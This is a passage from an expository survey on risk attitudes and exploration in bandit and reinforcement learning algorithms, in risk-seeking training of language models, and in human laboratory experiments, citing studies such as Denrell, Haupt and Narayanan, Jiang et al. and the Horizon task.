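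The result depends on the agent never ruling anything out. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let them fly, but never testing the idea. Most people would call that good judgment, although it meant accepting a small chance of missing something wonderful.

An agent with ordinary probabilities can make the same decision. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another either always yields 0, or yields 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a one-half chance that the second action always yields 0 and a one-quarter chance that it yields 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start and keeping it if it yields 1 is worth 0.5875 per round, more than 0.5. After a failed trial in round 100, the chance that it will ever yield 1 is only 1 in 103,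 and another trial is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If the action began to yield 1 in round 200, the agent would never find out. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, but in a dangerous environment, giving up on exploration may be what saves it. This protection depends on the agent's initial beliefs, because an agent that wrongly considers a fatal action promising will still try it.

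A trusted mentor can supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be close to optimal. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to having a mentor veto dangerous actions, since people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and be unable to recognize the danger if someone else proposes it.

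*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already obtained a limit on regret in environments with traps by letting an algorithm occasionally delegate an action to an adviser. According to Cohen and colleagues, the algorithm takes an action in a given situation only if it has seen the adviser take it there, and the adviser must always have some chance of choosing the best action. The analysis covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions.

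In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and they multiply the payoffs instead of adding them, so later rounds can't make up for a payoff of zero. They show that, in general, an algorithm must either consult the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, an algorithm can also learn it safely when mistakes can be catastrophic. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help then approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

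## Learning rules that create risk aversion, and risk seeking used to explore

A learner who gives up on an option after a bad result can avoid disaster, but never finds out whether the result was just bad luck. Over many choices, this can make a learner who is indifferent to risk behave as if they disliked it.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose a safe arm always pays 0 and a risky arm pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner starts with the risky arm and drops it for good once its average falls below 0. Half of all learners drop it after one play, and only 25 per cent are still on it after 10 plays, 8 per cent after 100 and 2.5 per cent after 1,000. An observer would see a strong preference for the safe arm, although these learners have only compared averages.

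When the arms have equal means, the mistake does not reduce the average reward. But if the risky arm wins with probability 0.6, it gains an average of 0.2 per round, and two thirds of learners still abandon it, because that is the chance that its total ever falls below zero, by the same calculation as for the gambler whose capital falls by 1.

Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They offered it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to risk aversion or unwillingness to change.

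As in the unlucky runs of KL-UCB, the cause is that learners keep testing an arm they overrate but not one they underrate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who don't drop an arm that looks bad but sample it less. For example, suppose a learner plays the ±1 arm once, then four more times after a gain but only once more after a loss. The final estimate averages 0.2 after an initial gain and −0.5 after an initial loss. Gains and losses are equally likely, so the estimate averages −0.15 overall, although the true mean is 0.

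Denrell showed in 2007 that even a learner with an optimal policy can come to prefer a sure payoff to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, because an optimal learner also stops exploring at some point. With a lopsided gamble, learners can instead come to prefer the gamble. If an arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 otherwise, its mean is 0, but 59 per cent of learners see only gains in their first five plays and will favour it over a safe 0.

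### Fast learning and little exploration

How strong the effect is depends on how the learner updates estimates and how often it tries the arm that looks worse. In a standard model from psychology, the learner keeps an estimate Q of the risky arm's payoff and revises it after each play:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff − old Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest result. If the safe arm pays *s*, the learner then plays the risky arm with probability

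1/(1 + exp(−β(Q − s)))

A small β means choosing almost at random, and a large β means nearly always taking the arm that looks better.

Suppose the risky arm's payoffs are normal with mean μ and variance σ². Just after a play, Q has a long-run average of μ, so the estimates are fair at that moment. But the learner waits 1 + exp(−β(Q − s)) rounds on average before the next play, and therefore holds low estimates for longer than high ones. Averaging over these waits gives the long-run share of rounds on the risky arm:

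1/(1 + exp(−β(μ − aσ² − s))), where a = αβ/(2(2 − α))

Someone who knew the odds, scored each arm by the mean-variance criterion with a penalty of *a* and applied the same choice rule would play the risky arm exactly as often as the learner, who has no such penalty. An observer who saw only each arm's share of plays couldn't tell the two apart.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated such learners in a task where caution is a mistake. The safe arm paid 1, while the risky arm averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A condition that Denrell derived implies that learners end up preferring the safe arm if α(β + 1) is above 2. The formula gives these long-run shares for the risky arm:

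| Learning rate α | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 16% | under 1% |

Up to a point, a slow learner gains by exploiting more, but a fast learner is harmed because it reacts so strongly to each bad draw. If the learner could also see what the risky arm would have returned in the rounds spent on the safe arm, those waits would no longer matter. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the share would rise from 16 to about 77 per cent.

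### Copying other learners

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier then let groups of ten simulated learners do the task side by side for 150 rounds. Each learner could see which arms the others chose but not what they earned. With weight *w*, the learner followed the group instead of its own estimates, and played the risky arm with probability

R^θ/(R^θ + S^θ)

where R and S are the numbers of learners on the risky and safe arms. At θ = 1 the learner copies in proportion to these numbers, and a higher θ exaggerates the majority's influence.

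Copying made most groups take the favourable risk more often. Suppose bad luck has left one learner with only a 1 per cent chance of trying the risky arm, while three in ten of the group are playing it. With w = 0.25 and θ = 1, the learner's chance rises to 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 8 per cent. The expected wait before the learner tries the arm again falls from 100 rounds to 12, and the new results can then correct the learner's estimate of it. With θ = 4 the minority has much less influence, and the wait is still about 64 rounds.

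In the simulations at θ = 1, a large copying weight removed almost all the combinations of α and β that led to excessive caution. At θ = 4, copying helped in many cases but made some learners who had been doing well more cautious. As *w* approached 1 and learners relied almost entirely on copying, their choices became no better than chance.

Copying did more than speed up learning. In runs of 1,075 rounds, slow learners caught up without copying, but copying still helped those with α(β + 1) between 2 and 4, who would otherwise have settled on the safe arm. When the risky arm had the lower mean, copying raised the share of risky choices in some settings but did not produce a similar switch towards the risky arm.

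Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also ran online experiments with 585 people, using similar tasks. Many participants were too cautious, and the influence of others encouraged them to take favourable risks, as the simulations had predicted. A model in which copying directly changed people's choices fitted the data better than one in which it changed their beliefs about the payoffs.

### An algorithm that ends up on the riskless arm

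The learners in these models either abandon an arm for good or gradually forget old results. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found the same bias in the ε-greedy algorithm, which does neither. In each round, it picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average payoff so far.

Their theorem says that the probability of choosing the riskless arm approaches 1, on the following conditions:

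- The probability ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring. For example, ε can equal 1/t.
- One arm pays a fixed amount, and no other arm has a higher mean.
- The other arms' payoffs have continuous, symmetric distributions. (The result also holds for an arm that pays +1 or −1.)

The proof tracks X, the sum of the risky arm's payoffs, when the safe arm pays 0 and the risky arm averages 0. The algorithm prefers the risky arm whenever X is positive. X changes only when the algorithm plays that arm, and each play is as likely to raise X as to lower it. If ε is 0.01, the algorithm plays the risky arm in 199 of every 200 rounds while X is positive and in 1 of every 200 while X is negative. Playing the risky arm 100 times therefore takes about 100 rounds while X is positive and 20,000 while X is negative. As ε shrinks, X is negative in almost all rounds.

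Haupt and Narayanan make this exact by looking at the last time X crossed zero, which lies further back as the run goes on. If X is positive now, it must have stayed positive through a long series of plays. The chance of that over *n* plays is about 1/√(πn), or 0.6 per cent for 10,000 plays.

When the means are equal, this preference does not lower the expected payoff. Haupt and Narayanan call an algorithm risk-neutral only if it chooses equally often among arms with the same mean, which is a stricter condition than indifference to risk. The bias lowers the expected payoff when the risky arm is better. The algorithm eventually finds the better arm, but in a simulation where the safe arm's reward was 0 and the risky arm's ranged from −1 to 1.2, it preferred the safe arm for a long time. With two arms and ε = 1/t, the algorithm makes only about five random plays of the risky arm in the first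 10,000 rounds, and about two more in the next 990,000.

In one of their examples, a lender's algorithm could keep turning down applicants whose repayments vary more, even if lending to them would be profitable, because refusing a loan has a certain payoff and granting one does not. They raise the same concern about recommendation systems, which could stop showing unusual content after a few poor results. These applications are still speculative, since the theorem and simulations don't use data from real lenders or websites.

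### Two ways to remove the bias

The first correction gives rare plays more weight by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that arm. With ε = 0.01, a payoff that arrives while X is negative counts about 14 times as much as usual. Below zero, X moves in only one round in 200 on average, but the variance of each move is 200 times as large. These effects cancel, so X spends half its time on each side of zero.

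The correction works only with enough exploration. Haupt and Narayanan prove that it works for two arms, one of them riskless, when ε equals t^(−1/2 + κ) for some κ between 0 and 1/2. (The exponent is printed as 1/2 + κ in the theorem, which would give probabilities above 1, but the appendix and the simulations use the negative sign.) In their simulations, the correction failed when ε was 1/t and also when they added a third arm.

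Statisticians would more naturally divide by the probability itself, because that removes the bias from the estimated payoff. In the simulations, however, this made the algorithm risk-seeking, even though its payoff estimates were unbiased. When X is below zero, it now makes such large jumps that it soon climbs back above, so the algorithm spends most of its time on the risky arm.

The second correction adds an optimism bonus of ρ√(ln t/n) to the average of an arm with *n* plays, as upper confidence rules do. The bonus grows while an arm goes unplayed, so the algorithm eventually tries every arm again. This correction works for any number of arms if ρ is large enough. Simulations with ρ = 2 showed almost no preference for safety, but the bias remained at ρ = 0.02. At that smaller value, an arm that averaged −0.5 over its first four plays would take about e^2500 rounds to overtake a safe arm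 with a reward of 0.

### Risk seeking as a source of optimism

An exploration bonus can also come from a utility function that favours risk. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, gives the learner an exponential utility that is convex instead of concave, so that an uncertain value is worth more than its average. For a normally distributed value with mean *m* and variance *v*, the equivalent sure amount is

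m + v/(2τ)

where a smaller τ means a stronger liking for risk. In this method, called K-learning, *v* is the variance of the learner's beliefs about an arm's mean, not the variance of its payoffs. The learner therefore seeks out estimation uncertainty, and the bonus disappears as the evidence accumulates.

The learner doesn't have to pick τ by taste. Suppose ten arms look alike, each with an estimated mean of 0 and a standard error of *e*. For every τ, the expected value of the best arm is at most

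τ ln 10 + e²/(2τ)

This limit is tightest when τ is about 0.47e, which makes each arm's bonus about 1.07e. The right amount of risk seeking therefore shrinks as uncertainty falls, and the bonus is proportional to the standard error, much as in an upper confidence rule.

Under exponential utility, the sure equivalent of a sum of independent amounts is the sum of their sure equivalents. This property, also useful in the priority rule for risk-averse choosers, lets the learner work backwards through a problem in which each action affects what happens next. For problems with *S* situations, *A* actions and episodes of *L* steps, O'Donoghue proves that expected regret over *T* steps grows no faster than L^(3/2)√(SAT), ignoring logarithms. This bound is within a factor of *L* of a known lower bound for such problems, though the two rest on somewhat different assumptions.

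A later version, which works with neural networks, is described in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) as a game between two players. One chooses actions to maximize the optimistic value, and the other adjusts τ to minimize the optimism. The resulting program outperformed other exploration methods on DeepSea, a test designed to require sustained exploration, and improved results on Atari video games. The aim throughout is a high expected total, so risk seeking is only a way to explore.

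### Why seeking noise is not seeking information

The device goes wrong if the learner applies it to the spread of payoffs. On the second commuting route, which leaves 30 or 14 minutes with equal probability, a τ of 8 adds a bonus for uncertainty of 4/n minutes after *n* mornings, which is 4 minutes after one morning but only a few seconds after 64. If the commuter instead applies the same utility to each morning's result, they will permanently value the route at about 25.5 minutes, although it averages 22. They would always choose it over a route that leaves exactly 25 minutes, and would learn nothing by doing so.

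This confusion became a practical problem with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. That distribution describes how much rewards vary, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of uncertainty about their average. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a simple example. One action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, another always pays 0.9, and the program has already learned both payoff distributions. Thompson sampling should draw from beliefs about the mean payoffs, in which case it always picks the second action. If the program draws from the payoff distributions instead, it draws a 1 for the first action half the time and picks it. It then earns 0.2 less per round on average than if it always picked the second action, and this loss doesn't shrink with experience.

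Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, found the same failure in simulations with ten arms. The best arm had a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. A learner whose bonus was proportional to the estimated standard deviation kept choosing the noisy arms. They fixed this by multiplying the bonus by √(ln t/t), which falls from 0.21 in round 100 to 0.03 in round 10,000. They also based the bonus on only the upper half of the distribution, because the purpose of exploring is to find rewards that are better than expected.

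With both changes, their program scored an average of 483 per cent higher across 49 Atari games than the program they started from. That average is partly due to very large gains in a few games, such as *Venture*. The repair is also crude, because the bonus shrinks with the total number of rounds, even for an arm that the learner has hardly tried and still knows little about.

A better solution is to measure doubt and noise separately. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a method that Clements and co-authors introduced in 2020. The program trains several copies of its model and compares their predictions. Suppose one copy predicts equally likely payoffs of 0 and 10, and another predicts 2 and 12. The variance between the copies is 1, which estimates the doubt that more data would reduce. Their averaged prediction, 1 or 11, has a variance of 25, which estimates the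 noise. The two add up to 26, the variance of all four numbers.

A program that estimates its doubt about an action's value separately from the noise in the action's results can seek the first and avoid the second, as *OVD-Explorer* (2023) does. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) combines exploration with risk aversion in a planning algorithm that tries to keep costs low. The algorithm scores each option with a risk-averse exponential measure, then subtracts a bonus for options it has tried less often. Separate settings control risk aversion and exploration, but they aren't fully independent. For costs between −1 and 1, raising the risk aversion parameter from 1 to 3 multiplies the guaranteed limit on the algorithm's average error by about 55, so a more cautious planner may need many more trials.

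Other methods change the learner's attitude to risk as it learns. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) mentions one that starts risk-seeking and gradually becomes risk-averse, and another that varies the risk criterion at random so that no single kind of noise attracts the learner for long.

### Language models trained to find rare good answers

Since 2025, researchers have used risk-seeking objectives to train language models. In the usual training, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a checker scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not, and training makes the correct answers more likely. This raises the average score, but the model may settle on a few familiar approaches and lose others that would have solved harder problems.

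Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced the average reward for each problem with

(1/β) ln E(exp(β × reward))

Here β measures risk seeking. When β is near zero, the formula gives the average reward, and when β is very large, it gives the highest reward the model could obtain. At β = 2, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.25 to the objective, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent on an easy one adds 0.05. Under the average reward, each improvement adds 0.10.

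The objection about noise doesn't apply here because the checker always gives the same answer the same score. All the spread in scores comes from the model's own varied answers. The best possible model under either objective is one that always answers correctly, so the choice of objective changes only the path that training takes.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 arms that each paid a fixed reward. The best arm paid 1, but the learner began by playing mostly arms near one that paid 0.6. With β below 4 it stayed there, and with β of 4 or more it found the best arm. To see why, suppose there are three arms, worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and the learner plays them in 1, 80 and 19 per cent of rounds. A step of ordinary training shifts so much probability from the worthless arm to the 0.6 arm that the best arm's share falls too. At β = 6, the best arm's share rises. Jiang and colleagues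 also prove that beyond some point, raising β to make the learner more risk seeking slows progress.

They then trained five language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of competition problems. They compared the results with those from GRPO, a standard training method that uses the average reward. The table gives average results for three of the models. The first figure is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and the second is the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts.

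| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gain over 32 attempts was therefore between 3 and 5 percentage points, with little or no loss on a single attempt. Some rival methods that aim directly at success over many attempts did better over 32. With the second model, one of them solved 51.0 per cent of problems in 32 attempts, but only 26.2 per cent in one attempt.

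The wider exploration had a small drawback. With the second model, 8 per cent of problems were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under risk-seeking training, while 3 per cent showed the reverse. However, another 3 per cent were always solved under GRPO but only usually solved under risk-seeking training, against 1 per cent that showed the reverse. With two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, risk-seeking training beat GRPO but solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both were allowed a very large number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best answers were too far from where these models began.

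For some tasks, only the best result matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single problem as the model tried to solve it. Their aim was to find one outstanding solution. Like Weitzman's searcher, who keeps only the best prize, someone with this aim can discard every failure and so has good reason to value a wide spread of results. The researchers used the same exponential objective as Jiang and colleagues, apart from a scale factor, but adjusted β during training. Their method, TTT-Discover, also builds on earlier solutions, which it picks by the best result each has led to, plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

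The model, gpt-oss-120b, made 25,600 attempts per problem at a cost of about $500. It beat the best earlier results on most of the problems they tried:

- On a mathematical problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.
- In a contest to write fast code for graphics processors, its program took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry.
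- In a past programming contest, it scored 567,062, just above the human winner's 566,997. The best of 25,600 attempts without training scored 554,171.

To test how much the risk-seeking objective contributed to these results, Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on the graphics task. The times below are their own measurements, so they differ slightly from the contest result.

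| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |
| Risk-seeking, β fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Risk-seeking, β adjusted | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |

Replacing the average reward with the risk-seeking objective cut the time by 39 per cent when the model could build on earlier solutions, but made almost no difference when it could not. The comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

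Both methods depend on reliable scores. If the score for a given answer varied by chance, the exponential objective would also reward that variation. At β = 4, an answer that scored 1 or 0 with equal probability would be worth 0.83, more than one that always scored 0.6, so training would favour the noisier answer despite its lower average score.

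## Laboratory experiments on risk and exploration

A programmer can set a learner's attitude to risk and its exploration bonus separately, but a psychologist can observe only what people choose. Someone who tries an unfamiliar arm may want to learn about it, like how much its rewards vary, or expect it to pay well. Experimenters therefore change a feature of the task that should affect one of these motives more than the others, such as the number of choices left, whether the arms are labelled as safe or risky, or whether people earn rewards while they sample.

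### Changing the number of choices left

Information is useless to someone who is about to make a last choice, whereas a dislike of spread applies to the last choice as much as to any other. Robert Wilson and co-authors built the Horizon task on this difference in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). The task consists of many short games with two arms, which work as follows in the version by Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*:

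1. Each arm pays between 1 and 99 points, with a standard deviation of 8 around a mean that stays fixed for the whole game.
2. The computer dictates the first four choices. In some games the person plays one arm once and the other three times, and in the rest they play each arm twice.
3. The person then has either one free choice or six.

Without the dictated rounds, people would mostly play the arm that gave better rewards, so the less familiar arm would tend to look worse too. For the same reason, the analysis uses only the first free choice. At that choice, the standard error of the average is 8 points for an arm played once and 4.6 for an arm played three times.

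Researchers measure directed exploration by how much more often people pick the less familiar arm when they have six choices left instead of one. They measure random exploration by making the same comparison for the arm with the lower mean, when people have seen both arms equally often. In the 2014 experiment, both measures showed an increase with six choices left. The increase in random exploration is harder to interpret, because an error on the first of six choices loses a smaller share of the total and can still be corrected. People may therefore choose more randomly because they take less care, rather than to explore.

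Krueger and colleagues added games in which every payoff was a loss, and analysed 34 people after excluding five who did no better than chance. Directed and random exploration were the same for losses as for gains. But people had a stronger preference for the less familiar arm when facing losses, and this increase was just as large when they had only one choice left, so it can't have been a search for information.

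Krueger and colleagues found that different expectations for gains and losses fitted the data better than a taste for gambling when facing losses. Suppose someone expects an arm to yield 40 points and gives this expectation the weight of one observed outcome. If both arms have averaged 50 so far, the person's estimate is 45 for the arm seen once and 47.5 for the arm seen three times, so the familiar arm looks better. If the same person expects a loss of 40 and both arms have averaged a loss of 50, the estimates are −45 and −47.5, so the unfamiliar arm looks better. This person is pessimistic about gains and optimistic about losses, and may neither like nor dislike uncertainty.

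The games with one free choice provide a baseline for each person. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out, subtracting this baseline controls for individual attitudes to ambiguity. The subtraction doesn't completely remove the influence of risk aversion, however. In the earlier one-trial example, a person with a risk aversion of 0.2 explored only when at least eleven rounds were left. Comparing one round with six would wrongly suggest that this person had no interest in information.

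Expected utility theory gives little reason to expect such caution at these stakes. Krueger and colleagues paid a performance bonus of at most $3 for about 1,120 free choices, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The task also can't measure attitudes to a known spread of rewards, because both arms always have the same standard deviation.

### Labelling arms as safe or risky

Samuel Gershman's 2019 design varies the spread of payoffs. A safe arm pays the same amount throughout a block of rounds, while a risky arm's payoffs vary around a fixed mean. People see which arm is safe and which is risky, but have to learn the amounts. Tomov, Truong and colleagues used this design while scanning the brains of 31 people in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020).

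When one arm is risky and the other is safe, directed exploration should shift choices towards the risky arm, even if the two means are equal. When both arms are risky, random exploration should make people less sensitive to the difference in means than when both are safe. The shift towards the risky arm was clear (p = 0.000005 for the comparison between risky-left and risky-right blocks). The difference in sensitivity was in the expected direction but weak (p = 0.07), which Tomov and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

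They also fitted a formula to individual choices:

P(choose arm 1) = Φ(0.166V + 0.175RU + 0.005V/TU)

V is the difference between the arms' estimated means. RU, relative uncertainty, is the difference between the standard deviations of the person's beliefs about those means, and TU, total uncertainty, combines the two standard deviations. Φ converts the result into a probability. If two arms have equal estimated means but the standard deviation for one is 2 points larger, the formula gives a 64 per cent chance that the person chooses that arm.

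The last term, which represents random exploration, is usually tiny. When V and TU are both 3, it adds 0.005 to a first term of 0.498. It matters only when TU is close to zero, which happens once a person has tried two safe arms and knows exactly what each pays. A model with all three terms still fitted better than simpler ones, and people whose choices responded more to relative uncertainty also earned more (r = 0.47).

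In this design, the risky arm has both more spread in its rewards and a less certain mean, so a preference for spread would produce the same shift as an attraction to uncertainty. More plays could separate the two, because uncertainty about the mean shrinks while the spread remains. In the fitted formula, the attraction fades as uncertainty shrinks, but none of the models Tomov and colleagues compared included a constant preference for spread. The experiment also didn't compare short horizons with long ones.

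The brain scans give some support for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Activity in one part of the right prefrontal cortex varied with relative uncertainty, and activity in another part varied with total uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues chose these two regions in advance from an earlier study. In a whole-brain search, the first region did not pass the correction for multiple comparisons. In the second region, the effects of the two kinds of uncertainty did not differ significantly (p = 0.09).

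### Sampling without rewards

More radical experiments let people gather information without earning anything from it. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) describe "observe-or-bet" tasks in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*. In each round, people either watch which of two lights comes on and earn nothing, or bet on one of them without seeing the result. In another popular task, people sample two options freely before making one choice that counts.

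Even when samples are free, people may be tempted to look longer at the option that seems better. Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026) removed this temptation in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* by replacing points with colours. Each of two shapes produced mostly blue or mostly orange shades, and people drew from them 8, 12, 16 or 20 times without knowing when the sequence would end. In one condition, they earned money for drawing a target colour, as in an ordinary bandit problem. In the other, they earned money only for correctly naming one shape's main colour at the end, so no colour was better than another while they sampled.

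The best plan in the second condition is always to draw from the shape whose colour is less certain. The 27 people in the main analysis tended to do this between the 7th and 19th draws, more than they did when colours earned money. But at the start they drew repeatedly from one shape, then repeatedly from the other, and between the 2nd and 5th draws they favoured the shape they already knew better. Alméras and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier group of 27.

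People repeated choices early on even though they had no rewards to exploit and no bad payoffs to avoid. In an ordinary bandit task, this repetition would look like exploitation or a dislike of the unknown. People may find it easier to learn about one thing at a time. The repetition was weaker in a third condition, where people knew the target colour from the start but earned money only for identifying it at the end.

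*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* similarly reports that participants sometimes approached uncertainty and sometimes avoided it. They learned about card decks on four tables and found out only afterwards which colour would earn a reward. Avoiding uncertainty was associated with faster decisions and didn't impair learning.

These tasks show that people can avoid an uncertain option for reasons unrelated to risk aversion or to how much reward they would give up for information. The tasks can't measure either of these because they remove the payoffs.

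### A pull towards the unknown and a push away from it

Curiosity and caution can also influence choices at the same time. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, looked for both in the choices of 62 people who played about 500 rounds with six arms. Three blue arms each paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and three red arms each paid 2, 0 or −2. The odds for all arms of one colour could change without warning, so that good arms became bad and vice versa. This happened on average every 16 rounds for blue and every 4 for red.

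The model that fitted best valued an arm that the person was not currently playing as

estimated mean − estimation uncertainty + chance that the odds have just changed

with the last term applying to arms of the same colour as the one being played. For the arm being played, the last term is subtracted instead. People therefore avoided arms they knew little about, but looked around when they suspected a change. Adding the dislike of estimation uncertainty to a model that already included the response to change improved the fit for 82 per cent of people.

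Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts also simulated the task. Choosers who avoided estimation uncertainty earned more than those who sought it, and those who also responded to change earned the most. Choosers lose less by avoiding unfamiliar arms when the odds on those arms will soon change anyway. The choosers also made some random choices, so they kept learning about other arms even without a bonus for exploring them.

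The two motives may not be the only explanation for people's choices. Someone who simply leaves an arm after a surprising result would also seem to respond to a possible change in the odds. The red arms had larger swings and changed more often, so a dislike of large swings could look like a dislike of estimation uncertainty. The model can't be used to tell these dislikes apart, because it assumes that people are indifferent to risk.

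Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, measured both kinds of uncertainty in one task while recording EEG from 25 people. Their "novelty" is estimation uncertainty, and their "variability" is risk. In each of 120 rounds, people chose between a safe path that gave 6 apples and a risky path that gave between 0 and 12. The risky path averaged 9.6 apples in one context and 2.4 in the other, and the context changed at random. In some rounds, people could give a ranger one apple to learn the context before choosing.

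People chose the two paths about equally often when they didn't know the context. Both paths then averaged 6 apples, but the risky one had a standard deviation of 4.9, so the even split shows no overall aversion to risk. People usually paid the ranger when they could. Paying doesn't require curiosity, because someone who knows the odds can then take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one. This averages 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying, compared with 6 without asking.

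Novelty and variability were both associated with activity in the frontal and central regions, and novelty was also associated with activity in the parietal regions. Zhang and colleagues also report that a model based on active inference, a theory in which people act partly to reduce uncertainty, explained choices better than two reinforcement learning models. Neither reinforcement learning model had a parameter for an information bonus, so the comparison supports including some value for information more than it supports active inference in particular.

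### Do people explore too little?

Economists usually compare people's choices with the optimal strategy. Hudja and Woods (2024) report in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* that people tend to explore too little when they choose between a known arm and an unknown one, and too much when several arms are unknown.

In an early experiment, Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) varied the discount rate and the value of the information from exploring. Neither affected how much people explored. Hudja and Woods warn in their survey that the design made it hard to accurately measure willingness to explore, so the experiment could have missed a real response.

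Separate rounds are one source of imprecision in measuring the cutoff belief, the probability that an arm is good below which a person gives up on it. Suppose a good arm pays half the time, a bad arm never pays, and a person starts out thinking each equally likely. One failure lowers the probability that the arm is good from 1/2 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/5. If the person gives up after the second failure, their cutoff could be anywhere between 1/5 and 1/3. If a higher discount rate moved the cutoff from 0.22 to 0.30, the person would still give up after the second failure, and the experiment would not detect the change.

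Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested the exponential bandit model, in which a good arm pays at random moments and a bad arm never pays. Their task ran in nearly continuous time, so they could measure more precisely when people stopped exploring. When the initial odds, the safe payoff or the discount factor changed, people adjusted how much they explored in the direction the theory predicted. But they responded too little to the initial odds and the safe payoff, and they typically stopped exploring too soon.

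Risk aversion is an obvious possible explanation, because it raises the cutoff belief in this model when the unknown arm's payments are larger than the safe ones. Another possible explanation is how experimenters create discounting. They usually give the game a fixed chance of ending after each choice, and a random ending makes risk-averse people less willing to explore, as in the one-trial example.

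Hudja and Woods conclude that neither explanation accounts for the lack of exploration, and that people may have mistaken beliefs about exploring. In their 2020 working paper, summarised in Woods's *List of Experimental Economics Papers*, they had instead fitted a model with several possible biases and found support for risk aversion, along with errors in updating beliefs and in weighing probabilities. Such models can easily attribute behaviour to the wrong cause, since a curved utility function and an overly pessimistic belief can both make a person give up early. The published conclusion is more reliable, but the change shows that the evidence against risk aversion isn't overwhelming.

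Ambiguity aversion is another possibility, and Christopher Anderson's 2012 paper tests for it. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, people in one of Anderson's experiments chose between two arms with unknown success rates, and in another they bought information about such arms. People who undervalue information in general should explore too little in the first experiment and pay too little for information in the second, while people who dislike unknown odds should be reluctant to try an unfamiliar arm but eager to buy information that removes the uncertainty.

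Anderson found that people valued untried arms below the optimal level but were willing to pay more than the optimal amount for information. Aversion to ambiguity can produce both results. Suppose there is one round and two arms, each of which pays 1 with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person who doesn't mind ambiguity values either arm at 0.50. Learning one arm's probability before choosing raises the expected payoff to 0.625, so the information is worth 0.125. A person who subtracts 0.10 from the value of any arm whose probability is unknown values each arm at only 0.40, but the same information raises the value of the choice to 0.58, so it is worth 0.18.

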